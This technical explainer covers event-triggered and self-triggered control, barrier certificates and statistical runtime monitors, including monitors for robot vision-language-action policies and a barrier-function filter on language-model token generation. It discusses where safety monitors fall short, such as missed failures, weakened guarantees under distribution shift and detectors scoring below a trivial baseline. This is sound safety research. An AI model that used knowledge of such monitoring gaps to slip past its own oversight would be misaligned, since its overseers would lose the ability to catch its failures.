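Event-triggered control reduces control updates but not sensor readings. The periodic version needs only as many readings as an ordinary timer, and only self-triggered control can take readings less often when the plant is far from danger. A digital computer can't monitor a signal continuously, so an event-triggered design that runs on one becomes periodic with a short period T. Like any other check at fixed intervals, it then needs a margin for the time between tests.

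### Tabuada's rule for stability

Most early work on event-triggered control was about *stability*, meaning that the plant returns to a target state and stays there, as when a controller balances a pendulum upright. The usual proof relies on a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing whenever the plant is away from the target. V is like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the height keeps falling, the marble ends up at the bottom.

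Let x be the plant's deviation from the target and e the difference between the last reading and the current state. The controller acts on the old reading, x + e, instead of on x. Suppose that

dV/dt ≤ −A|x| + B|e|.

The term A|x| is the rate at which V would fall with a fresh reading, and B|e| is the most that the old reading can take away from it. Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions*, review a rule that Paulo Tabuada published in 2007. The controller updates as soon as B|e| reaches a fixed fraction σ of A|x|, with σ less than 1. The update resets e to zero, so at every moment

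dV/dt ≤ −(1 − σ)A|x|.

The plant still approaches the target, only more slowly. In other words, the controller updates whenever the error since the last reading reaches a fixed fraction of the state's size. (The general rule allows other increasing functions in place of A|x| and B|e|.)

For example, a plant has one state variable, with dx/dt = u, and its controller is u = −x. With V = |x|, both A and B are 1. For σ = 0.5, the controller updates when |e| = 0.5|x|. If it updates at x = 3, it holds the action −3. After a third of a second, x is 2 and e is 1, so it updates again and holds the action −2. After another third of a second, x is 1.33 and e is 0.67, so it updates a third time.

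### The shortest gap between updates

A trigger rule is useless if it fires faster than the hardware can respond. A *minimum inter-event time* is a positive lower bound on the time between two triggered events. In the example, this bound is a third of a second, no matter how close x is to the target.

Tabuada's rule has such a bound because the error and the threshold shrink together. Suppose the state moves at a speed of at most L(|x| + |e|), so that the motion dies out as the plant settles. Let y be the ratio |e|/|x|, which starts at zero after each update. The error grows by at most L(|x| + |e|) per second, which adds at most L(1 + y) to the ratio. The state's size can shrink at the same speed, which adds at most yL(1 + y). Together:

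dy/dt ≤ L(1 + y)²

The size of x has dropped out. If the rule fires when the ratio reaches s, solving this inequality gives a gap of at least

s / (L(1 + s)).

With L = 1 and s = 0.5, this is exactly the third of a second in the example.

The trigger rule in that example does no better than a timer, since all its gaps are equal. In other systems, the gaps vary a good deal in ways that are hard to predict. Postoyan, Sanfelice and Heemels note in *Explaining the "mystery" of periodicity in inter-transmission times* that engineers generally know very little about when an event-triggered controller will transmit, which makes it difficult to decide how much network capacity to reserve for it.

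The worst case is *Zeno behaviour*, in which infinitely many events happen in a finite time. For example, gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 seconds and so on add up to two seconds, so a simulation of such a system would never get past that point. A system can also have no minimum gap between events without showing Zeno behaviour. Gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 seconds and so on add up to infinity, so time does move on, but the gaps eventually become too short for any real computer to keep up.

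### Why safety is harder

Tabuada's rule seems to extend naturally to safety if the margin h replaces the distance from the target. If an old reading can lower dh/dt by at most some multiple of |e|, the controller could update whenever this bound reaches a fixed fraction of αh. The barrier condition would then still hold with a slightly larger α.

Taylor and colleagues show that this rule does keep the plant safe, but that it can have no minimum gap. Their counterexample is a point in a disc of radius 1:

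dx₁/dt = x₂ + x₁u
dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₂u

The point circles the centre at one radian per second, and the action u moves it outwards when positive and inwards when negative. The margin is h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero at the edge of the disc. The controller is u = h/2, so the point spirals outwards more and more slowly. With continuous updates, dh/dt = −(x₁² + x₂²)h. This rate is never below −h inside the disc, so the barrier condition holds with α = 1.

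An old reading can lower dh/dt by about 2|e|, so the trigger rule fires when 2|e| = σh. Near the edge the point still moves at a speed of about 1 because it is still circling, so |e| grows by about 1 per second and reaches the threshold after roughly σh/2 seconds. For σ = 0.5, the time between updates is about 25 milliseconds at h = 0.1 and 0.25 milliseconds at h = 0.001. Ten seconds after passing h = 0.1, the controller would have to update about 800,000 times a second.

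The gaps between updates shrink towards zero, so they eventually become too short for any hardware. This isn't Zeno behaviour, because h never reaches zero in finite time and only finitely many updates occur in any finite period.

In stabilisation, the plant slows to a stop as it nears its target, so the error grows more slowly as the threshold shrinks. The threshold falls to zero at the edge of a safe set, but a plant near that edge may still be moving along it at full speed.

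In this example, a plain timer would be enough. If the controller updates once a second and starts an interval with margin h, the margin at the end is 1 − e^h(1 − h), where e ≈ 2.718. This is never negative for h between 0 and 1. The trigger rule fires so often because it counts all movement as error, including the circling, which doesn't change h. The counterexample shows that a rule that works for stability can fail for safety, but not that safety itself requires unlimited updates.

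### The repair and its cost

Taylor and colleagues restore the minimum gap by requiring a reserve. The controller must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh + d − L|e|

for some constant d > 0, where L now limits how much dh/dt can lose per unit of error. At the edge of the safe set with a fresh reading, h must therefore increase at a rate of at least d. In the simplest version of the new rule, the controller updates when L|e| = σd, with σ at most 1. What remains of the reserve is never negative, so the ordinary barrier condition holds at all times.

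The threshold σd is now the same everywhere. If the state moves at a speed of at most F, the error needs at least

σd / (LF)

seconds to reach it, and this is the minimum gap. Designers can raise the threshold further when h is large, which makes typical gaps longer but lets the plant approach the edge faster. It doesn't change the guaranteed minimum.

The controller for the disc has no reserve, because at the edge it only stops the plant from moving outwards. Taylor and colleagues solve this by guaranteeing a slightly larger set, h ≥ −b. A controller that pushes the plant back from outside the original set already pushes inwards at the edge of the larger one, which gives d = αb. For the disc with σ = 1, b = 0.1 increases the guaranteed radius by about 5% and gives a minimum gap of 37 milliseconds. With b = 0.01, the radius grows by only 0.5%, but the minimum gap falls to 4.4 milliseconds.

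In the simulation, the point stayed inside the original disc under both rules, so the weaker guarantee did not lead to an actual violation. An engineer who can't accept the larger set can design the controller for a smaller one, so that the enlarged version fits inside the true limits.

The repair doesn't work for the cart. Full braking can only hold its h constant, so enlarging the safe set creates no inward push.

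### Small disturbances

A minimum gap between events that is proved for an undisturbed plant may disappear in practice. Borgers and Heemels (2014), in *Event-separation properties of event-triggered control systems*, found that several popular trigger rules guarantee no positive minimum gap once there are disturbances or measurement noise, however small. They also identified rules that still guarantee one.

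In the one-variable example, suppose a steady disturbance of 0.001 per second pushes x towards the target, so that dx/dt = u − 0.001 for positive x. The rule |e| = 0.5|x| still fires each time x has fallen by a third. Far from the target, this takes about a third of a second, as before. Close to the target, x moves mainly because of the disturbance, which doesn't shrink with x, so each gap between updates is about two thirds as long as the one before. Starting from x = 0.001, infinitely many updates fit into about 0.66 seconds, which is Zeno behaviour. A smaller disturbance causes the same problem, but closer to the target.

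Measurement noise causes a similar problem. If a sensor's readings fluctuate by 0.00001, noise alone triggers the rule once its threshold falls below that amount.

One remedy is to add a constant to the threshold. For example, the rule could fire at |e| = 0.5|x| + 0.01. The controller then tolerates an error of 0.01 even at the target, so x settles near zero instead of at zero. The repaired safety rule already has such a constant, σd. An extra disturbance of speed w lowers its minimum gap only to σd/(L(F + w)), but the designer must also reserve part of d for the disturbance's effect on h. To handle noise, the constant must be larger than any jump the noise can cause in the reading.

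### Computing the next check in advance

If the network may apply full throttle until the next check, the cart needs h ≥ 2vT + aT², as with a fixed timer. Solving for T gives the longest permitted wait:

T = (√(v² + ah) − v) / a

At v = 10 m/s, with a = 5 m/s², the next check can wait up to 1.46 seconds when the cart is 50 m from the wall. If the network applies full throttle for that time, the cart reaches the check at 17.3 m/s and 30 m from the wall, just far enough to stop. At d = 10 m and v = 10 m/s, h is zero, so the next check must happen immediately.

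Now suppose the network holds the speed at 10 m/s, starting from 50 m, while the computer still plans for the worst case. The checks happen as follows:

| Check | Time | Distance from wall | Permitted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 50.0 m | 1.46 s |
| 2 | 1.46 s | 35.4 m | 1.01 s |
| 3 | 2.48 s | 25.2 m | 0.65 s |
| 4 | 3.13 s | 18.7 m | 0.40 s |
| 5 | 3.53 s | 14.7 m | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 3.75 s | 12.5 m | 0.12 s |
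| 7 | 3.87 s | 11.3 m | 0.06 s |

Each wait near the end is about half the previous one. If the checks continued, infinitely many would happen before the cart reached 10 m at four seconds, so this simple rule also has Zeno behaviour.

A practical version brakes once the permitted wait falls below the minimum time the computer needs between checks. If that minimum is 0.1 seconds, the backup controller takes over at check 7 and the cart stops 1.3 m from the wall. A fixed timer of 0.1 seconds with the same worst-case test would have needed 39 checks and started braking at 12 m. As the cart slows, the permitted wait grows again. It passes 0.1 seconds at about 6.2 m/s, and control could then return to the network.

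The computer can wait even longer if the action is guaranteed not to change. At constant speed, h falls by 10 m per second, so the first check could wait four seconds. The cart would then be at the edge of the safe set and would have to brake immediately.

Yang, Belta and Tron (2019), in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems Using Control Barrier Functions*, use the known action to schedule the next update. At each update, a quadratic program chooses an action that meets the barrier condition and decreases a Lyapunov function. The computer then bounds how far the state could move while the plant holds that action, and uses this bound to calculate a *safe period* during which the barrier condition can't fail. It calculates a second period for progress towards the target, and schedules the next update for the end of the shorter one. The bound on the movement grows exponentially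 with time, so the method tends to underestimate long safe periods.

They tested it on a plant like the cart, but with position limits on both sides, at −10 and 10. The waits became much shorter as the plant approached the lower limit, and settled at about 0.32 seconds near the target. A controller with a fixed interval of 0.75 seconds broke the lower limit between the third and fourth second. So an arbitrary timer can fail, but a faster one might have been safe. Near the target, the self-triggered controller updated more than twice as often as the timer. Their proof that the waits don't shrink to zero also covers only the approach to the target, not the approach to the edge of the safe set, where the cart has its problem.

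Kooi, Maghenem and Sanfelice, in *Self-Triggered Control to Guarantee Forward Pre-Invariance with Uniformly Positive Inter-Event Times*, deal with the edge directly. They compute two safe waits and use the longer one:

- The margin divided by the fastest rate at which it could fall, h/M. This is long deep inside the safe set and shrinks to zero at the edge.
- Twice the current inward push divided by the fastest rate at which that push could wear off, 2p/N. This stays positive at the edge if the controller pushes inwards there.

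The second formula follows from the same reasoning as the second-order margin for fixed intervals. After t seconds, h has changed by at least pt − ½Nt², which stays nonnegative until t = 2p/N, so even a plant that starts exactly on the edge stays safe for that long. For the cart, p is zero at the edge, so the formula again gives a wait of zero.

Kooi and colleagues compared several rules by simulating a plant with two state variables from one starting point. The event-triggered rule in the table updates each time the state reaches the edge of the safe set, so it needs continuous measurement.

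| Rule | Average wait | Shortest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Event-triggered | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Older self-triggered rule | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| New rule, look-ahead adjusted to the plant's speed | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| New rule, choosing each wait with the next one in mind | 0.92 | 0.425 |

The last version had a longer average wait than the event-triggered rule, even though it read the state only at updates. Updating before the last possible moment can increase the average wait, because it can leave the plant in a state from which the next wait is much longer. The two versions of the new rule in the table use the settings that worked best in this test. With a poor setting, the first version's average wait fell to 0.19.

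The safety of a long wait also depends more heavily on the model being accurate. Suppose the "wall" is really a truck backing towards the cart at 2 m/s. During the 1.46-second wait, the truck comes 2.9 m closer. If the network has applied full throttle, the cart then needs 30 m to stop and has only 27 m. An event-triggered sensor would have detected that the gap was closing too fast. A self-triggered controller has to allow for such possibilities when it computes the wait, which makes the wait shorter.

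### Learned controllers with few updates

The trigger rules described so far were designed after the controller. In *Neural Event-Triggered Control with Optimal Scheduling*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train the controller to need few updates. They train one network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function V. The controller updates when using an old reading has slowed the fall of V by a fixed fraction of the required rate.

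Two training methods are used to lengthen the gap between updates. The *path integral* method simulates the plant up to its first update and penalises the network if that update comes early. This requires calculating how each parameter affects the time of the update. The *Monte Carlo* method avoids these simulations by using a proved lower bound on the gap. The bound is larger when the controller's output changes slowly with the state, so the method penalises networks whose output changes quickly. When the output changes slowly, an old reading does less harm because a fresh one would have led to nearly the same action.

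They tested both methods on three simulated systems: a gene network with two variables, the chaotic Lorenz equations with three, and a cell model with 100. The comparison includes *neural Lyapunov control*, an existing method that trains a controller and V without regard to the number of updates. The numbers are averages over five runs.

| Method | Gene network | Lorenz | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
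| Neural Lyapunov control | 23 updates | 1,602 updates | 15 updates |
| Path integral | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| Monte Carlo | 4 | 13 | 2 |

On the Lorenz system, the shortest gap between updates was about 0.00000004 time units with neural Lyapunov control and about 0.01 with the Monte Carlo method. Fewer updates could matter a great deal for the gene network, because each update represents a dose of a drug, and a patient or cell culture can receive only a few.

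Limiting a controller to very few updates can make it less accurate. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues allowed at most ten updates, the Monte Carlo controller for the cell model had a mean squared error of 1.66, compared with 0.00000005 for the path integral controller. The Monte Carlo method trained much faster, however, taking 32 time units on the gene network compared with 1,230 for the path integral method.

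These savings don't extend to sensing or computing. The trigger rule compares the old action with the one the network would choose now, so the network must run at every test of the rule. On the Lorenz system, the actuators receive only 13 new commands, but the sensors and the network run throughout. The experiments also use plants without random noise, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues leave noisy plants to later work. Given Borgers and Heemels' result, the minimum gaps may not hold when there is noise.

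The guarantee also covers stability but not safety, so a plant that reliably reaches its target may still pass through an unsafe state on the way.

In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) choose the trigger rule for a network that is already trained. They enclose each neuron's output between two straight lines, much as offline verifiers do. This turns the stability proof into an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The solution gives the trigger rule's parameters and a region of starting states from which the loop provably settles at its target.

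The test case is a simulated inverted pendulum. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and it imitates a slower controller that plans ahead. One run lasts 800 steps of 0.01 seconds. In the periodic event-triggered version, the computer tests the rule every one to four steps and sends the state to the network only when the rule fires.

| Steps between tests | Tests | Transmissions | Share of tests that led to a transmission |
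|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 739 | 92% |
| 2 | 400 | 351 | 88% |
| 3 | 267 | 242 | 91% |
| 4 | 200 | 179 | 90% |

Ma and colleagues report that the slowest version sent 78% fewer messages than transmitting at every step would have. Most of that saving comes from testing less often. A plain timer that transmitted every four steps would have sent 200 messages, and the trigger rule sent only 21 fewer. Slower testing also made the pendulum follow its target less closely and shrank the region of provably stable starting states.

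In the self-triggered version, the computer predicts the pendulum's future states after each transmission and chooses the next transmission time, up to ten steps ahead. It transmitted 222, 219 and 218 times from three different starting states. The sensor needs to read the state only at those times, about 220 times instead of 800. That is one reading every 3.6 steps on average, close to the rate of a timer set to four steps, so these counts don't show that choosing each time individually was better than choosing a good fixed interval. The self-triggered proof also leaves out network delays, so its guarantee doesn't cover messages that arrive late.

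## How can a monitor tell that a guarantee has failed?

A stochastic barrier certificate, the function B whose expected value never rises, bounds the probability of harm only while the real system behaves like the model. If the faulty motor doubles x often enough, B rises on average and the bound no longer holds. A single doubling doesn't show that this has happened, because the motor also doubles x occasionally when the certificate is valid. A monitor therefore has to test after every step, using noisy data, whether B has started to rise on average.

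### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The usual statistical tool is the *p-value*, the probability of data at least as extreme as the actual data if the hypothesis is true. Suppose an engineer collects a preset number of measurements and raises an alarm if p ≤ α, with α = 0.05. A valid certificate then causes a false alarm at most 5% of the time. (Here α is the permitted probability of a false alarm, not the rate in the barrier condition.)

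Each time a monitor recomputes its p-value, noise alone can push the value below the threshold and cause a false alarm. The test assumes a fixed sample size, but stopping as soon as the p-value is small makes the sample size random, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains. With enough data, the probability of a false alarm approaches 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015). In an example from *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) with α = 0.10, that probability reaches 70% after 500 observations.

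Scientists make the same mistake when they check their results during an experiment and stop once the p-value is low enough. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) mentions a study whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion, partly because the team had peeked at the data.

### Betting against the certificate

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that an engineer can check as often as necessary. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets at every step that B will rise. If δ is the change in B and λ ≥ 0 is the size of the bet, the step multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λδ. After t steps the gambler has

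M = (1 + λ₁δ₁)(1 + λ₂δ₂) … (1 + λₜδₜ).

The gambler must choose each λ before seeing the next δ, and no factor may be negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected δ is never positive, so each factor is at most 1 on average and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. A large M is then unlikely, so the monitor raises the alarm when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

*Ville's inequality* states that a valid certificate triggers this alarm with probability at most α, however long the monitor runs. The proof is the one for the barrier certificate, with M in place of B. Freeze M at the alarm, when it is at least 1/α, and let q be the probability of an alarm by step N. Then:

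q/α ≤ E[frozen M] ≤ 1, so q ≤ α.

An "anytime-valid" test limits the rate of false positives no matter how often the data are checked. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared such a test with ordinary p-values in 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect, testing after every tenth respondent. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while the anytime-valid test's false positive rate stayed below 5%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) adds that engineers can average the evidence from several anytime-valid tests without any correction, even if the tests depend on each other.

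### How much to bet

Suppose B never falls by more than 0.02 in a step. Then the factor 1 + λδ can't be negative if λ is at most 50. With λ = 20 and a steady rise of 0.01 per step, each factor is 1.2. M is 18.5 after 16 steps and 22.2 after 17, so the alarm for α = 0.05 comes at step 17.

Noise slows detection. If B rises by 0.02 three times out of four and otherwise falls by 0.02, the average rise is still 0.01. With λ = 20, the factors are 1.4 and 0.6, M typically grows by 13% per step, and the alarm takes about 24 steps. Betting too much can make M shrink even when the certificate is false. With λ = 45, the factors are 1.9 and 0.1, and M typically shrinks by 9% per step.

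Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, let the bet adapt to the data. Their monitor computes

λ = (sum of past changes in B) / (sum of their squares),

giving recent changes more weight, and bets nothing if the result is negative. In the noisy example this ratio is about 25, which is the bet that makes M grow fastest. Older changes have to fade, because otherwise the sum of changes is just B now minus B at the start, and an early fall could hide a recent rise.

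The monitor also keeps λ at or below 1/B. Since B is never negative, it can fall by at most its current value, so this limit keeps every factor at or above zero without a model of the system. If λ were always exactly 1/B, M would equal B(now)/B(start), which measures how much B has grown. This test is also valid, but it loses evidence whenever B falls.

### A threshold that changes over time

If a run has a known maximum length of K steps, the designer may want to ignore brief disturbances at the start, or react to them faster. Cao and colleagues replace the threshold 1/α with a^(K−t)/α at step t, where the parameter a controls patience. The table applies this to the steady example above, with α = 0.05 and K = 400.

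| K·ln(a) | Threshold at the start | Threshold at the end | Limit on false alarms | Alarm at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.4 | 20 | 13.6% | 12 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 5% | 17 |
| 4 | 1,092 | 20 | 5% | 37 |

The limits follow from Ville's inequality. A patient monitor (a > 1) never has a threshold below 20, so it can't raise more false alarms than a monitor with a constant threshold of 20. An impatient monitor (a < 1) starts below 20, and its lowest threshold determines its limit. Cao and colleagues prove that if a preset threshold falls below 1/α at any step, it can't keep the false-alarm probability at or below α for every possible evidence process.

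The limit on the probability of a false alarm applies to each run separately. Over 1,000 runs with α = 0.05, a monitor checking a valid certificate could raise up to 50 false alarms on average. To keep the probability of even one false alarm across all the runs below 5%, the engineer can divide α by 1,000. The constant threshold then rises to 20,000, and the alarm in the steady example comes at step 55.

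### Tests on valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, with α = 0.05. For the two systems with valid certificates, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state under the constant threshold was 0.9% for the first and zero for the second.

They then invalidated the second system's certificate by adding a disturbance from step 100 onwards. The adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of the starting states, compared with 18% for the monitor that always bets 1/B. For a third system, whose neural network certificate was wrong from the beginning, the figures were 79% and 24%.

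An alarm rate above 5% is evidence that the certificate is wrong, but it doesn't mean the monitor catches most bad runs. With the patient threshold, only about 47% of all runs raised an alarm on each of the two systems with invalid certificates. The disturbed system never left its safe set, so its alarms correctly indicated an invalid certificate but not a dangerous run. On the third system, 42.9% of runs left the safe set. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%, so more than half of the failures still happened.

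Ville's inequality limits false alarms when the certificate is valid, but it does not limit such misses. A monitor that never bets would satisfy it, since M would stay at 1. Evidence also takes time to build up. Suppose the faulty motor starts at x = 1 with the certificate B = |x|³/8. If the first step doubles x, the system is already unsafe, but even the largest permitted bet has raised M only to 8. A failure can also happen while the certificate is valid, because the certificate allows a small probability of harm.

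### A robot arm with faults

Cao and colleagues also monitored π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, the policy opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers trained one certificate per task on 20 fault-free runs, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They then introduced six kinds of fault, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force.

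Without the monitor, the arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs, which lasted up to 300 steps (15 seconds). The table shows the results when an alarm locked the arm in place, with α = 0.1.

| K·ln(a) | Limit on false alarms | Runs with an alarm | Runs that still left the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 137 | 19 |
| 0 | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| 4 | 10% | 63 | 65 |

The impatient monitor prevented the most exits, but its guarantee is weaker than one would expect from α = 0.1. It raised no alarm in 30 runs without faults. In most of the exits it missed, the arm left the workspace too fast, within 35 to 39 steps.

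Locking the arm doesn't complete the task, and only 10 of the faulty runs succeeded with the monitor, compared with 12 without it. Cao and colleagues then used recorded faulty runs to estimate how the arm responded to commands, and corrected the commands accordingly. With this correction, 101 runs succeeded and only one left the workspace.

### Error bands from past runs

A *predictive monitor* forecasts whether the system will become unsafe. The forecast usually comes from a neural network, so the engineer needs to know how far off it might be. *Conformal prediction* estimates this error from past runs that the network didn't see in training.

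For each of k such runs, the engineer calculates

R = predicted safety margin − actual safety margin.

A positive R means that the forecast was too optimistic. The engineer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and picks the one at position (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound C. If the next run comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking, so it is at most C with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the noise.

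With 19 runs and α = 0.05, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so C is the largest of the 19 errors. With 18 runs, the position is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There are only 18 errors, so the method gives no finite bound.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022). A network predicted whether the aircraft would drop below 750 metres in the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the prediction error was at most C in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor declared safe was safe. In 100 runs of a simulated car with a controller trained by imitation, the monitor declared one unsafe run safe.

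If this monitor warns whenever the predicted margin is C or less, a failure without a warning requires an error greater than C. The probability that a run fails without a warning is therefore at most α. This guarantee limits missed failures only as a share of all runs. If 2% of runs fail, a monitor with α = 0.05 could miss every failure and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms.

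Many robot monitors calculate a failure score at each step and calibrate the alarm threshold only on successful runs, which limits false alarms. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest as the threshold. Because each run contributes its highest score, the chance of a false alarm is limited to 5% over the whole run, not just at one check. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies the threshold over the run, since scores can drift even when nothing is wrong.

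Such a threshold doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect any failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that such a guarantee would require failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions in which failures occur. It adds that the false-alarm limit is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 19 runs may give a higher rate.

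### When conditions change

Conformal prediction relies on the new run being like the calibration runs. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much the guarantee can weaken when the runs differ. The *coverage*, the probability that the error stays within the band, can fall by as much as the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event.

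The engineer can correct for this by aiming higher, at 1 − α + ε. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.04, the target is 99%, which requires at least 99 calibration runs instead of 19. If ε is as large as α, no finite band is enough.

A small change to a system can make the ordinary band miss its target. In one F-16 example, Zhao and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the altitude noise from 3 to 3.5 feet. The ordinary band fell short of its 80% target, but the wider band, which used ε = 0.142 to allow for the change, met it. In a simulated swarm of five drones, reducing the reference speed from 6 to 5.9 was enough to make the ordinary band fall short. Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from data on the changed system, which an engineer may not have before deployment.

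It is hard to predict how much a given change will reduce coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight supply-chain classification tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected the change in all eight, but their results had almost no relation to how much coverage fell.

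Coverage can also become too high, which makes a monitor needlessly strict. *Green SARC* (2026) calibrated a limit for AI agents on short conversations and applied it to long ones. Coverage was 98.8% instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work it could have accepted. Adaptive conformal inference, which widens the band after a miss and narrows it after a success, brought coverage back to 90.0%. This works when errors do little harm and the outcome is soon known, but not when a miss could destroy a robot before the band can adjust.

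Calibration data can also include changed conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added distracting objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate a failure detector. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that are correct with the share of failures detected. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
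|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| With changed conditions | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The extra data helped in every case. But on the real robot with π0, most runs failed, so always predicting failure scored higher than either detector. The added runs don't restore the conformal guarantee unless they match the conditions the robot later meets.

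### Is it the monitor or the schedule?

A monitored system often differs from an unmonitored one in other ways, so a better result doesn't prove that the monitor caused it. *The Unexpired Plan* (Zhao and Scherer, 2026) separates the monitor's effect from that of other differences for *diffusion policies*, which generate robot actions by refining random noise over many passes through a network. This is slow, so engineers add an accelerator that reuses earlier calculations. The accelerator usually has a built-in check that compares stored values with fresh ones to decide whether reuse is safe. In one test, this check approved all of the roughly 161,000 logged reuses, while the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 6%.

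The monitor compares the accelerated actions with the original policy's own plan. The policy plans several actions ahead but carries out only the first two before planning again, so the monitor can use the rest of the plan without extra computation. If the accelerated actions differ from the plan by more than 15%, the robot carries out the planned actions instead, and the accelerator switches to a slower setting for the rest of the run. A second check detects repeated output, because an accelerator that merely copied the old plan would pass the first check.

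The plan runs out after a few calls, so the full policy has to run at regular intervals. Those regular runs could prevent failures even without the checks, so Zhao and Scherer also ran the same schedule with both checks turned off. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the full policy.

| Policy or task | Accelerator alone | Schedule, checks off | Schedule and monitor | Speed-up with monitor |
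|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 1.55× |
| π0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.67× |
| MetaWorld | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 3.09× |
| PushT | −9.4 | −6.2 | +1.2 | 1.75× |
| Peg insertion | −8.7 | −6.7 | −0.2 | 1.96× |

The schedule was enough in the first three cases, where even the accelerator alone did little harm, but the monitor made a clear difference in the other two. Peg insertion is the stronger test because Zhao and Scherer ran it after they had settled every part of the design, though they chose it because they expected the schedule to fail there. With the accelerator that had reduced success to 6%, the schedule alone still lost 79.2 points, while the monitored version lost 0.3. But the monitor rejected so much that the policy ran only 1.05 times as fast as the original.

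The response to an alarm mattered as much as the signal. Even when the check used the exact error in every action, letting the accelerator resume after each rejection led to a loss of 20.6 points, because small errors kept building up. Turning the accelerator off for the rest of the run after the first rejection reduced the loss to 1.1 points.

Zhao and Scherer also measured missed failures by inserting damaged actions into simulated runs, and they estimate that the two checks together miss 4.5% of them. They measured this rate only for the kinds of damage they tested, so it isn't a guarantee, and it doesn't cover errors that stay below the threshold. One accelerator on PushT typically deviated by 9%, under the 15% limit, and lost 22.8 points with the monitor running.

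## Can a control filter keep generated text safe?

To put a safety filter on a language model, engineers must first choose what counts as the state, the action and the margin h. The simplest state is the text so far, which grows by one token at each step. The filter then changes how the next token is drawn, for example by setting the probabilities of some candidates to zero.

The other choice is the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to those probabilities. Each token enters a language model as a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer changes each list, partly using other tokens' lists. After the last layer, the last token's list determines the next token's probabilities. These lists have a fixed length and their values vary continuously, so a filter can shift them slightly in some direction, which it can't do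 to a word.

In both cases, h comes from a *classifier*, usually a smaller network trained to score text. If the score is the probability that a text is toxic and the limit is 0.5, then h = 0.5 − score.

### Removing tokens

Text changes only when a new token arrives, so the barrier condition takes its discrete form:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

Each token may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin h. If γ = 0, h may never fall, and if γ = 1, the next text only has to be safe (h ≥ 0), which is plain blocking. If a text starts with h(0) ≥ 0, its margin after k tokens is at least (1 − γ)^k · h(0), so h never becomes negative. The text doesn't change between tokens, so a filter that checks every token needs no extra margin for the time between checks.

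Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, built a filter on this condition and called the combined system CBF-LLM. (Their γ is 1 minus the γ used here.) The filter tries out candidate tokens, computes h for each resulting text, and removes the tokens that violate the condition. Suppose h is 0.5 now and γ is 0.2, so the next text needs h ≥ 0.4:

| Candidate | Original probability | h if added | Filtered probability |
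|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.10 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.45 | 60% |
| C | 20% | 0.60 | 40% |

Plain blocking would allow token A because h would still be positive. The barrier condition removes token A because it would use up 80% of the margin in one step. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion gives the permitted distribution closest to the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This distribution corresponds to the closest permitted action in a filter for a vehicle.

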